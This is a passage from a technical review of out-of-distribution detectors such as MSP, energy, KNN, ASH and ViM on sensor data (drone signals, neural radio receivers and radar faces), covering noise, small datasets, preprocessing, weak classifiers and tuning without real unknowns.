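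A fixed penalty can still raise AUROC if the classifier assigns most of the unknown drones to a few classes with large penalties. Feng and colleagues gave the gradient term four times the weight of the energy score because that setting worked best in their tests. If those tests included the unknown drones, the 1.2-point gain may be specific to those drones.

Softmax looks much better on drone images in one paper, with an AUROC of 91.81%, than in the other, with a detection rate of 42.90%. These results don't necessarily conflict. Feng and colleagues used five drone types as unknowns and a different network, and a detector with a good AUROC can do badly at a particular threshold, as the worked example with 20 ID scores showed. For anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system near an airport, the detection rate is more useful than the AUROC, but only if it is reported with the false alarm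 rate.

### Noise in the drone tests

Both papers add artificial noise to the recordings to produce SNRs from −15 to 15 dB in steps of 2 dB. At −15 dB, the noise has about 32 times the power of the signal. In Li and colleagues' curves, every method improves as the SNR rises, and the methods that use only sequences do worst. Feng and colleagues average accuracy, recall, F1 score and AUROC, and report that their method's lead over the others on this average is largest between −15 and −5 dB.

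These curves show how well the detectors work with noise that was in the network's training data. Both papers add the noise before dividing the recordings into training, validation and test sets, so every noise level is in-distribution. Neither paper mentions keeping all versions of a recording in the same set, so the test set may also contain training recordings with different noise added. That would make the known drones look more familiar than they should. KNN would benefit most, since its bank could hold a near-copy of the test input.

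Low SNR can also cause MSP to miss unknown drones. Background noise is one of the recorded categories, and a network trained on it as a class may assign a very faint unknown drone to it with high confidence, because the input is almost entirely noise. Reporting detection separately for inputs classified as background would show how often this happens.

Natural changes in conditions are harder to simulate. On a third dataset, Li and colleagues compared drones in plain view of the receiver with drones behind obstacles, whose signals were on average 20 dB weaker. The average identification measure was 28% higher in plain view than behind obstacles, where identification accuracy was 73.34%. They give no separate figure for unknown drones behind obstacles, so it's unclear whether the weaker signals would mostly cause false alarms or missed unknowns.

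### Receivers that output bits

A neural receiver poses a different problem because it has no short list of classes. It takes the grid of signal values that a phone sends over a short time and a range of frequencies, and works out the transmitted bits. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* describes a well-known design, DeepRx, which replaces the separate steps of a conventional receiver with a single convolutional network. For each bit, the network outputs a log-likelihood ratio l, called a soft bit, whose sign gives the more likely value and whose size gives the confidence.

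If each possible string of bits counted as a class, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ classes, about 10³⁰, for messages of only 100 bits. No training set could hold even two examples of most of them. The Mahalanobis detector described earlier needs a mean for each class, and KL Matching needs an average output for each class, so neither can work in its usual form.

MSP and energy don't need class averages, and both turn out to be easy to compute. If the network treats the bits as independent, the probability of the likeliest string is the product of the confidences in the separate bits. With 100 bits at 0.99 each, it is 0.37, and with 100 bits at 0.9 each, it is about 0.00003. The sum over all 2¹⁰⁰ strings in the energy score also splits into one term per bit:

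−E = Σ_i log(exp(l_i/2) + exp(−l_i/2)).

This formula assigns the logits l/2 and −l/2 to the two values of each bit. Using l and 0 instead would give the same probabilities, but −E would then depend mainly on how many ones the message contained.

Even in the symmetrical form, both scores mostly track signal quality. A noisier signal makes every bit less certain, which lowers both the product and the sum. A faint signal should count as in-distribution for a receiver trained at many SNRs, but these scores would flag it. They might also give a good score to a signal with little noise but an unfamiliar kind of distortion.

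Feature-based detectors avoid the class problem. One could average each feature channel over the whole grid to get a single vector per input, then fit one Gaussian to all the training vectors. KNN and ViM's residual could use the same vectors. As with sound, averaging can dilute a local disturbance. The features probably also vary gradually with SNR instead of forming clusters, so the training vectors would have to cover the full range of SNRs.

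What counts as OOD also changes, because a neural receiver predicts bits. A bit is always 0 or 1, so there are no new classes and every shift is a covariate shift. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) discusses a public version of DeepRx with 1.23 million parameters, trained on a fixed set of simulated channels with Doppler shifts (changes in frequency caused by movement) of up to 500 Hz. At a carrier frequency of 3.5 GHz, 500 Hz corresponds to about 154 km/h, so a phone on a train at 300 km/h would be well outside the training range. According to the paper, researchers typically evaluate neural receivers within the training distribution and acknowledge that performance outside it is an open problem.

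The train is a problem only if it stops the receiver from decoding the bits correctly. Mobile networks already use ordinary checksums to detect many decoding failures after the fact. An OOD detector would have to add something, for instance by warning before failures accumulate or by showing that the cause is an unfamiliar channel and not just a weak signal.

### Faces seen by radar

The radar study does test MSP directly, with strange results. *FARE* (Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises faces with a small 60 GHz radar placed 25 cm away. The radar sends pulses of steadily rising frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two gives the distance. Changes in the echo from one pulse to the next give the speed. The network receives an image with distance on one axis and speed on the other, plus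 a second version that combines several measurements to bring out small facial movements.

Five people were in-distribution and eleven others were OOD. The training set had 53,536 frames, and the test used 27,428 frames of the known people and 22,458 of the unknown ones. Kahya and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-34 to classify the five faces, which it did with 99.15% accuracy, and applied ten existing detectors to it. They report AUROC separately for each known person. The table shows the range and the mean (in %) for the detectors introduced earlier, and for FARE:

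| Detector | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.0 | 15.9 | 5.6 |
| MSP | 26.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| ReAct | 25.1 | 56.0 | 41.3 |
| Energy | 29.4 | 67.2 | 46.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.6 | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| ODIN | 48.5 | 59.8 | 53.2 |
| Largest logit | 51.1 | 56.6 | 53.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.7 |
| KL Matching | 67.9 | 91.2 | 77.9 |
| FARE | 90.9 | 98.0 | 95.8 |

As reported, MSP does worse than chance for all five people, ranking unknown faces as more familiar than known ones, but several details suggest that some scores had the wrong sign. The clearest case is GradNorm, whose AUROC of 0.0% for two people means that it separated known from unknown faces perfectly but in the wrong order. With the sign reversed, its mean AUROC would be 94.4%, close to FARE's.

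MSP is a less certain case. Reversing its scores would give AUROCs between 54.8% and 73.9%, which are unimpressive but ordinary. The KL Matching results also suggest a reversed sign, because KL Matching uses the same softmax outputs as MSP and usually ranks inputs in a similar order. Suppose there are only two classes, and the average output for one of them is 0.99 and 0.01. A more confident output of 0.999 and 0.001 diverges from that average by 0.007, while a less confident output of 0.8 and 0.2 diverges by 0.43, so both detectors would rate the less confident input as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Yet for one person KL Matching has an AUROC of 91.2% and MSP has 26.1%. A reversed sign for MSP is the simplest explanation, though the published figures can't prove it.

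Sign errors can't explain all of these results. With five classes, −E can exceed the largest logit by at most log 5, or about 1.6, so the two scores normally give similar results. For one person they differ by 27 points, and reversing either one doesn't make them agree across the five people. For the second person, GradNorm's printed AUROC of 15.9% and FPR95 of 63.3% can't both be right, because that FPR95 requires an AUROC of at least 34.9%. The 63.3 also appears in the neighbouring column for that person, so it may be a copying mistake. Until someone repeats the comparison, the low scores are poor evidence that image detectors fail on radar.

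FARE's own detector is related to ViM's residual. Kahya and colleagues first train a separate classifier with a triplet loss, which pulls frames of the same person together and pushes different people apart. They then freeze it and attach a small linear autoencoder to the output of each layer, six in all because the first two layers handle the two images separately. The score is the total reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder can reproduce only vectors in a limited subspace, so its error measures how far an input's features are from the subspace that training frames occupy. FARE measures this distance at every layer, while ViM uses only the penultimate features. The method is post-hoc in the sense that the classifier's weights stay fixed in the second stage, but it requires further training on ID data.

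The first layer's autoencoders alone gave an AUROC of 89.83%, and adding the later layers raised it in steps to 96.91% (an overall figure that differs slightly from the mean over the five people). So most of the separation came from features close to the raw radar image. This may be because faces differ in simple ways on radar, or because the detector responds to the recording session. Kahya and colleagues recorded two-minute sessions on different days and in different rooms, but they don't say whether a known person's training and test frames came from separate sessions. If they came from the same sessions, a known person's test frames would share a room and a day with the training frames, and a stranger's might not.

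Recording the five known people again in a new room would show which explanation is right. The same recordings could also be used for the missing test of KNN. FARE already identifies each face by finding the nearest stored feature vectors, so getting the distance to them takes almost no extra computation, but Kahya and colleagues use the neighbours only to classify.

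## Why does a detector's rank change between images and signals?

A detector may rank differently on signals because of the signals themselves, or because sensor studies tend to use smaller datasets, different networks and less accurate classifiers. The studies of sound, radio and radar described above change several of these at once, so they can't show which one matters. Experiments on images give fairly direct support for two of the causes below, low classifier accuracy and negative activations. The others are mostly inferred from how the detectors work.

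### A known signal that gets noisier

Suppose a classifier has learned from strong signals and a known transmitter then moves away. If the system scales each recording to unit energy, as Mondal and Sundaramoorthi did, noise makes up a growing share of that energy. The amplitude of the transmitter's signal falls to √(SNR / (1 + SNR)), where SNR is a ratio, not a decibel value. This amplitude is 0.995 at 20 dB, 0.71 at 0 dB and 0.30 at −10 dB.

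The features that identify the transmitter may then respond more weakly, while others begin to respond to the noise. The toy classifier shows how this could affect the scores. In this invented example, noise moves the features of the ID input x halfway towards (1, 1, 1, 1), then three quarters of the way. The ViM column gives the familiarity score with α = 2.

| Input | Features | Length | MSP | −E | ASH-S | KNN distance | ViM |
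|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, high SNR | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5.5 | 0.94 | 5.07 | 15.7 | 0 | 5.07 |
| x, medium SNR | 3, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.74 | 3.31 | 11.4 | 0.19 | 2.31 |
| x, low SNR | 2, 1.25, 1, 0.75 | 2.7 | 0.54 | 2.61 | 9.3 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| w (OOD), high SNR | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 4.2 | 0.49 | 3.72 | 8.8 | 0.44 | 3.72 |

Every detector scores x as less familiar as the noise increases. If the threshold is just loose enough to accept (4, 2, 1, 0), another strong signal of the same class, both noisy versions of x are rejected under all five scores. The classifier still labels both correctly, so the user loses two correct answers.

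Energy and ViM score the low-SNR version of x as less familiar than w, which is OOD, because both depend on the overall level of the logits. ViM also penalises the noise in the fourth feature. MSP, ASH-S and KNN still score x as slightly more familiar than w. KNN does not depend on the length of the feature vector, and ASH-S partly compensates for the lower logit level because its multiplier rises from 3.1 to 4.7 as the activation spreads out. Other numbers could give a different order, but low SNR should most affect scores that depend on the length of the feature vector.

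Whether noise shortens feature vectors depends on the type of noise. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites findings that the length of feature vectors reflects image quality in face recognition. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) measured this length in networks trained on photographs of faces. It fell as blur increased but rose with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. If networks trained on radio signals behave similarly, steady receiver noise and short bursts of interference could shift the energy score in opposite directions.

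Detectors respond differently to short feature vectors. When *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shrank the feature vectors of OOD images to about half their original length, the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepted all of them as ID. A Mahalanobis detector might therefore accept a faint unknown signal, while MSP might reject a faint known one. Dividing each vector by its length, as KNN does, reduces this dependence on length. It should also help with known inputs that look OOD only because their vectors are unusually long, such as the perfect picture of a cat described in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024).

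The depth of the layer a detector uses may also matter. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) measured how strongly the features of a ResNet-18 react to Gaussian noise and fog in images. The proportion of stable features was high in early layers and fell steadily with depth. All four detectors use the penultimate features or the logits, which noise may have distorted the most.

Measurements of detection at different SNRs are scarce, and the available ones don't involve the four detectors. *Classification of Common Waveforms Including a Watchdog for Unknown Signals* (2021) used reconstruction error and detected more than 95% of unknown waveforms at 0 dB. *Denoising neural networks for magnetic resonance spectroscopy* (2022) trained an ensemble of networks to remove noise and used their disagreement as a warning sign. Moving the signal from 0 to 300 Hz increased the disagreement at high SNR but not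 at low SNR, so noise can hide an unfamiliar signal as well as make a familiar one look strange. The SNR curves in the drone papers don't provide the missing measurements, because the classifiers were trained at every noise level.

Echoes and a new receiver's filters change a signal's shape as well as its strength, so they should rotate the feature vector more than they shorten it. That would hurt KNN and add to ViM's residual, but this is conjecture. Echoes may have contributed to the difficulty of the second day in the POWDER recordings, but that study doesn't separate their effect from other differences between the days.

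Researchers could isolate the effect of noise by training a classifier only on strong signals, then adding noise in steps to the same known and unknown test recordings. At each SNR they would record the feature length, the AUROC of all four detectors and the share of known signals that a fixed threshold rejects. A second run could apply measured echoes while keeping the SNR constant.

### Small datasets and narrow layers

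KNN, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance all rely on stored or summarised training features, so a small dataset should hurt them more directly than MSP or ASH. This problem rarely appears with large image datasets. *MM++* (2026) cut the data for a normalised Mahalanobis score from 1.28 million ImageNet images to 115,000, with a negligible effect on AUROC. The network, ViT-B/16, has 768 features, so even the smaller set had about 150 images per feature.

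An experiment on text comes closer to the size of many sensor datasets. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested classifiers that sort users' requests by purpose, also with 768 features. It compared the plain covariance estimate Σ with corrected versions, including shrinkage, which typically replaces Σ with

(1 − λ)Σ + λcI,

where I is the identity matrix, c is the average variance of the features and λ is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances, which an estimate from few examples tends to put too low. With five examples per class, the corrections helped on all the datasets. Even the dataset with 150 classes then had only 750 examples, too few for a plain 768 × 768 covariance matrix to have an inverse. With ten examples per class, the plain estimate was competitive there. The Mahalanobis results in *TS-OOD* might therefore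 improve with shrinkage, since some of its training sets have fewer than 100 ID examples.

A small feature bank may not hurt KNN much. When Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of the ImageNet bank, about 13 images per class, detection didn't get worse. But their network had learned its features from the full dataset, whereas a small sensor dataset produces both a small bank and poorly trained features. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a network on a large sensor dataset and shrinking only the bank, then retraining the network on the smaller set. If KNN failed only after retraining, the features would be the cause.

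Sensor classifiers often have fewer than ten classes, which should make detection easier in one respect. In the text study, detection worsened as the number of classes grew, and using all 150 reduced the average distance between ID and OOD inputs by 37%. But a network needs few directions to separate a few classes, and it may discard everything else. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a particularly severe loss of feature dimensions in networks trained on a single domain, such as one type of image. Many sensor classifiers also train on a single kind of data, but it is an open question whether they lose as many dimensions.

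Such a loss should affect ViM first. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that training compresses the features into the principal subspace, making networks insensitive to simple geometric structures. That would explain why ViM accepted plain black, white and grey images in the test by Bitterwolf and colleagues. But the evidence on compact features is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing each class into a tight cluster harms detection, yet its best method includes dividing features by their length, which also encourages collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) links collapse to a trade-off between detecting OOD inputs and generalising to them.

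Widening a network doesn't reliably improve detection. In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) varied the size of convolutional networks and transformers. As size increased, post-hoc detection got worse near the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit its training data, and then improved again. Sometimes a network below the threshold detected best. They also analysed a linear two-class model with Gaussian inputs, whose threshold is reached when the number of features equals the number of training examples. With 75 training examples, 75 features would therefore be a bad choice in that model, but the threshold for a deep network is harder to predict.

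A layer's width may also affect OOD detection mainly by changing the network's accuracy. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) found that networks of different depths but similar accuracy detected OOD inputs about equally well. A fair test of narrow layers would therefore compare networks with matched accuracy whose penultimate layers have, say, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 features. The inference that narrow layers make ViM's residual unreliable has not yet been tested this way.

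### Activations and pooling

Guglielmo and Masana showed, when they introduced Ranked Activation Shift, that negative activations hurt ASH on several image networks. Most of those networks also differ from a ResNet in many other ways, so isolating the effect of negative activations would require training one sensor network several times and changing only its final activation function. KNN and MSP should be less affected, since neither relies on activations being positive.

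Recurrent networks could have an additional problem if their final features lie between −1 and 1, because the feature length and the logits then have fixed upper limits. These limits prevent the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues described, but they also restrict the differences in level that energy and ASH use. The LSTM did worst in *TS-OOD*, but that study didn't test ASH, and other differences between the networks could explain the LSTM's poor results.

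Image classifiers usually average their features over all positions, while time-series networks may use the last time step, the average, the maximum or some combination. Lunardi and colleagues join the average and the maximum in HyperTF. Noise affects the two very differently. For 100 independent noise values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the maximum is typically about 2.5. For 10,000 values, the figures are 0.01 and about 3.9. Maximum pooling could therefore make noisier or longer recordings produce larger features, the reverse of the falling-SNR example.

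The choice of pooling should matter most for energy, ASH and ViM, but it can also change the direction of the feature vector and so affect KNN. Researchers could test this by retraining only the last layer for each type of pooling and comparing the detectors on recordings of several lengths.

### Preprocessing the signal

Scaling an input before it reaches the network can change a detector's score. *On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters* (2025) divides each input by its largest absolute value and trains networks to detect whether a signal is present at SNRs from −30 to 5 dB. It doesn't test how the scaling affects OOD detection. But the scaling removes the absolute level, so if an unknown transmitter differs from a known one only in strength, their scaled inputs are identical and no detector can separate them.

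Scaling by the peak can also exaggerate the effect of a brief disturbance. If a click is ten times as large as the rest of a known signal, dividing by the peak shrinks the rest to a tenth of its usual size. If the features shrink in proportion, the result resembles the earlier faint copy of x, which had an MSP of 0.41 but a KNN distance of zero. MSP, energy and ASH would then be more likely than KNN to reject the signal. Scaling to unit energy would be less sensitive to a single click in a long recording.

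Taking logarithms creates a different problem by making the spectrogram more sensitive to background noise. Because log(cP) = log c + log P, a change of gain adds the same constant to every cell of a log spectrogram. If the background noise then doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002 while the strongest signal has a power of 1, a linear spectrogram barely changes. In a log spectrogram, every background cell rises by 0.3 (in base-10 logarithms), as much as the strongest signal's cell would if its power doubled. A noisier receiver could therefore change most of the image, and KNN and ViM may flag the input as out-of-distribution because of its unfamiliar background, even though the transmitter is known.

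Feng and colleagues use linear magnitudes and copy them into three identical channels to suit a network designed for colour images, while HyperTF takes the logarithm of the frequency magnitudes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of choosing linear or logarithmic magnitudes.

A direct test would train the same network separately on each combination of linear or log spectrograms with scaled or unscaled recordings. Changing only the gain of the test signals, then only the background noise, would show which scores depend on the equipment.

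### Weak classifiers

Low accuracy can change the ranking of detectors even if the detectors themselves behave consistently. If a classifier gets a share a of the ID inputs right, then

AUROC = a × A_right + (1 − a) × A_wrong,

where A_right compares correctly classified ID inputs with OOD inputs, and A_wrong does the same for misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues' image results give 90.72% and 67.70% for MSP, and 89.13% and 83.96% for KNN. If those figures stayed the same, MSP would win by 89.6% to 88.9% with a classifier that is 95% accurate. At 73.7%, the average accuracy of the ResNets in *TS-OOD*, KNN would win by 87.8% to 84.7%.

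Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested this cause more directly by training image classifiers on wrong labels from real annotation errors. They trained 396 classifiers of three types and ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each, including all four discussed here. The table shows each detector's median AUROC (in %) over seven OOD sets, using its best classifier. Clothing1M contains pictures from shopping websites.

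| Training labels | MSP | KNN | ASH | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.34 | 93.63 | 88.33 | 95.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 82.48 | 86.30 | 85.27 | 86.31 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 79.85 | 83.29 | 82.74 | 81.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | 70.92 | 75.67 | 74.13 | 75.31 |
| Clothing1M, clean | 77.57 | 85.32 | 81.53 | 88.99 |
| Clothing1M, 38% wrong | 66.02 | 85.50 | 74.89 | 83.09 |

KNN's lead over MSP grew on all three datasets when the labels got worse. On CIFAR-10, ASH went from three points behind MSP to almost three points ahead, and on Clothing1M, KNN overtook ViM. So rankings can change even without a move from images to signals. Worse labels can hurt distance-based scores too, as ViM lost slightly more than MSP on CIFAR-10.

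MSP's performance followed classifier accuracy more closely than any other detector's did. Its median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, which is roughly chance. ViM was one of four detectors with a median of at least 60%. KNN's median was no higher than 55%, far below the 84% that Krumpl and colleagues found on ImageNet, so KNN's advantage on a weak sensor classifier is hard to predict from image results.

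Random label errors generally harmed detection more than human errors at the same rate, even though accuracy was similar, so accuracy doesn't fully explain detection performance. One suggested explanation is that when errors cluster around certain classes or images, a network can learn which inputs are confusing, whereas random errors make it less confident about everything. Repeating the experiment on a large sensor dataset would show whether accuracy has a similar effect there.

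Low accuracy also can't explain MSP's near-OOD AUROC of 54.45% on UCR in the large test by Lunardi and colleagues, where the classification F1 score was 78.99%. If the network classified about 79% of the ID inputs correctly, the formula puts MSP's AUROC on those inputs at 69% at most, and that would require MSP to rank every misclassified input below every OOD one. MSP therefore did poorly even on correctly classified inputs, which adds to the earlier doubts about the network's logits.

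### The same failure without sensors

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found widespread detector failure in materials science, in a benchmark that involves no sensor signals. The benchmark covers graph neural networks, which represent a material as connected atoms and predict a property such as its refractive index or stiffness. It combines five prediction tasks, four networks and 15 ways of dividing the materials, such as holding out nitrides or cubic crystals. After they removed combinations with too few OOD materials, 264 settings remained.

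All 15 unsupervised post-hoc detectors had a median AUROC within one percentage point of 50%. The mean AUROC was 51.2% for KNN with k = 20, 51.6% for KNN on features shaped by ASH, and 50.9% for ViM's residual. The best detector, cosine similarity to the nearest training material, averaged 53.1%. MSP is not included because the networks predict numbers rather than class probabilities. For the same reason, ViM is used without its energy term and ASH without its usual score.

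To find out why the detectors failed, Yu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate ID from OOD features using the true labels. A probe shows whether the features contain usable information, though it can't serve as a detector for unknown inputs. The average probe AUROC was about 60% for refractive index and shear modulus, and about 50% for the other three tasks. In some settings for the first two tasks, a probe came close to 100% while cosine similarity stayed near 50% or 60%. On average, however, probes beat cosine similarity by only three to four points, so in most settings the features contain little information that a better detector could use.

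Yu and colleagues suggest that the prediction task determines what information the network keeps. Refractive index depends strongly on composition, so training a network to predict it favors features that preserve composition. Bulk modulus may depend on broader quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, which a network can capture without recording the details that separate the groups. In the three tasks where the probes failed, the materials often differed clearly in composition, but the features didn't reflect those differences. The pattern held for all four networks, which have between 64 and 256 features, so a narrow layer is unlikely to be the main cause.

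The test may also be harsher than it looks, because in 111 of the 264 settings the network's prediction error was no higher on OOD materials than on ID ones. In the other 153, cosine similarity's AUROC was about 18 points higher for each doubling of the ratio of OOD to ID error. The detectors were also poor at identifying unreliable predictions, which matters to users who might not mind missing a harmless difference. When Yu and colleagues used the scores to decide which predictions to discard, the detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between random and perfect choices.

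The benchmark shows that post-hoc detection can fail even without noise or signal preprocessing, but it doesn't show how detectors behave on sensor classifiers, whose features have to separate classes. Training the same kind of probe on a sensor classifier's features would help to locate a failure there. If the probe separated a new device or fault from the known ones and KNN didn't, the failure would be in the detector. If both failed on a reasonably large sample, the network would probably have discarded the difference.

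## How should a detector be chosen, tuned and tested for a new sensor?

No detector is reliably best across networks and kinds of data, so an engineer with a new sensor has to compare several on that sensor's own recordings. Scoring takes little compute. One pass through the network yields the penultimate features, and the engineer can compute all four scores offline from these, the weights of the last layer and some training data. Most of the work is collecting suitable recordings and tuning the detectors without real examples of unknown inputs.

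### What each detector needs

If a commercial classifier returns only class probabilities, MSP is the only one of the four detectors that can be used with it. ASH is a poor choice if the penultimate layer's activations can be negative, and ViM is a poor choice if that layer has only a few more features than there are classes.

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) measures the size and running time of all four on small networks. It uses the scores to search for the rotation or scaling that makes an input look most like the training data, rather than for detection, but the comparison is still informative. One network in the table classifies images of digits. The other is a recurrent network that classifies drawings stored as sequences of pen positions, which are closer to sensor data. Sizes include the network, and times are relative to the energy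 score.

| | MSP | KNN | ASH | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | class probabilities | features | features, last layer | features, last layer |
| Stored from training | nothing | bank of features | nothing | subspace and α |
| Settings | none | k | version, percentile | D |
| Size, digits (MB) | 18.7 | 229.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Size, pen strokes (MB) | 9.6 | 40.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Time, digits | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
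| Time, pen strokes | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Only KNN adds much storage, but its bank needs just 5 MB or so for a modest sensor dataset of 10,000 recordings with 128 features each. Search time is also modest. *From Global to Local* (2023) reports 1.51 milliseconds per image for a related nearest-neighbour method that searches all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, and less time with a smaller bank.

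The Mahalanobis distance can be slow on large networks, but speed is rarely a reason to avoid it on a sensor. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), it added 18% to the running time of a ResNet-50 and 112% to that of a transformer, though the code was not optimised. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measured 64.66 milliseconds per image for a normalised version on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the network's outputs. They state that the amount of computation is proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of features. By that rule, a sensor classifier with 10 classes and 128 features needs about 1/25,600 of the arithmetic needed for ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features.

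### Noise and perturbed inputs as stand-ins for unknowns

A method that improves detection at one setting can worsen it at another. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-B to the features before running KNN on CIFAR-10, pruning at the 40th percentile cut the FPR95 from 28.49% to 21.53%, but pruning at the 90th raised it to 37.54%. Tuning on whatever OOD data is available doesn't solve this problem. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of several detectors could change depending on which OOD images were used to tune them.

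The simplest substitute for real unknowns in tuning is random noise. Mondal and colleagues drew every pixel from a Gaussian with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, then clipped it to the valid range. But noise looks nothing like most real unknowns. Pasarkar and Dieng, who also tuned on noise, acknowledge that it may not represent the inputs a deployed system receives. In their comparison on three ImageNet networks, MSP averaged an AUROC of 81.69% with no tuning, compared with 79.12% for KNN and 62.10% for ASH. Two of those networks were transformers, on which ASH works poorly, so tuning is probably not the only cause of its low score.

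Noise is an even more doubtful substitute in radio. A receiver picks up noise whenever nobody is transmitting, and a known signal at low SNR consists mostly of noise. Tuning a detector to reject noise may therefore teach it to reject weak signals from known devices.

Another substitute is to perturb known inputs. The method that Mondal and colleagues used computes how each input value affects the training loss, then moves every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

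x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The perturbed input still belongs to a known class, so this is closer to an artificial covariate shift than to a new class. The values of ε used for images (0.005, 0.01 and 0.1) also can't be copied to other data. If a segment of 512 IQ pairs has unit energy, its 1,024 numbers have a typical size of 1/32, or about 0.03. The disturbance then has about a tenth of the signal's energy when ε is 0.01 and about ten times the signal's energy when ε is 0.1.

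### Simulated hold-out tuning

Mondal and colleagues propose using known classes as temporary unknowns:

1. Choose M classes at random and set aside all their data as simulated unknowns.
2. Train a variant of the network, with the same architecture, on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this with other random choices to get N variants.
4. Draw S balanced samples of simulated known and unknown inputs for each variant, and find the settings φ with the highest average AUROC:
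   φ* = argmax_φ (1/NS) Σᵢ Σⱼ AUROC(φ; variant i, sample j).
5. Do this for several values of M, and keep the one whose tuned detector does best on freshly drawn samples.
6. Apply the chosen settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

They search for φ with Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next settings to try based on the results so far. For a detector with one setting, such as KNN, trying a short list of values would also work.

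The tests included ASH-B, KNN and PLF (the seven-parameter shaping function). They did not include ViM or MSP, which has nothing to tune. The table shows AUROCs (in %) for each training set, averaged over the OOD sets. The results for full ImageNet are for a ResNet-50, and the rest are for a ResNet-18.

| Detector | Tuned on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
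| ASH-B | noise | 77.9 | 79.1 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| ASH-B | perturbed inputs | 81.0 | 79.2 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| ASH-B | held-out classes | 79.8 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| KNN | noise | 92.0 | 81.5 | 87.7 | 71.4 |
| KNN | perturbed inputs | 92.0 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 82.6 |
| KNN | held-out classes | 92.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 82.6 |
| PLF | noise | 86.0 | 67.6 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| PLF | perturbed inputs | 87.6 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
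| PLF | held-out classes | 89.3 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 86.4 |

Tuning on held-out classes clearly helps PLF. In 27 comparisons per detector, which count each OOD set separately and include a MobileNetV2 not shown in the table, held-out classes gave the best AUROC in 22 for PLF but only 4 for ASH-B. Perturbed inputs were best in 16 of the ASH-B comparisons. For KNN, the tuning method hardly mattered, except that tuning on noise lowered its score by 11 points on ImageNet. Noise images may be so easy to detect that many values of k separate them equally well, which would give the search little basis for choosing among them.

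Mondal and colleagues also compared their results with OpenOOD's results for detectors tuned on real OOD images. With tuning on held-out classes instead, KNN and ASH-B scored at most 1.7 points lower on any near-OOD or far-OOD average, and ASH-B scored more than two points higher on CIFAR-10. PLF scored up to 3.4 points lower. Tuning on held-out classes therefore helps PLF most when the alternative is noise or perturbed inputs, but PLF also has the most to gain from real OOD examples.

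The rule for choosing M is flawed because it compares AUROCs from different tasks. It may favour the value whose held-out classes are easiest to detect over one whose held-out classes are more like real unknowns. On ImageNet-200, the reported results for ASH-B, KNN and PLF each match the worst of the four values tried (tied for worst in KNN's case), about 0.9 points below the best. That loss is small, and fixing M in advance would avoid most of the training. Trying every value meant training 50 networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each architecture on the full ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues put each experiment at roughly 30 minutes on a workstation but don't say whether this includes training the variants, which it almost certainly doesn't for ImageNet.

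The procedure needs some changes for sensor data. As published, it draws the simulated known inputs from the same data that trained the variant, so they look more familiar than new recordings would. KNN is especially vulnerable because, if its bank contains the input itself, the nearest distance is zero and k = 1 looks far better than it is. Using separate validation recordings of the known classes avoids this.

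The held-out classes should also match the unknowns that the detector is meant to catch. In their radio test, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi trained six variants, each without two of the six classes. Each class was one base station on one day. In 12 of the 15 possible pairs, the two classes come from different stations, so the variant still trains on data from both stations, recorded on the other day. Holding out such a pair simulates a change of day more than a new transmitter. To simulate a new device, the engineer has to hold out every recording of it.

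Finally, the method needs at least three classes, because removing one of two would leave nothing to classify. The variants also have fewer classes than the final network, so the tuned value of ViM's D is easier to carry over if it is expressed as a multiple of the number of classes or as a fraction of the number of features.

### Designing the test

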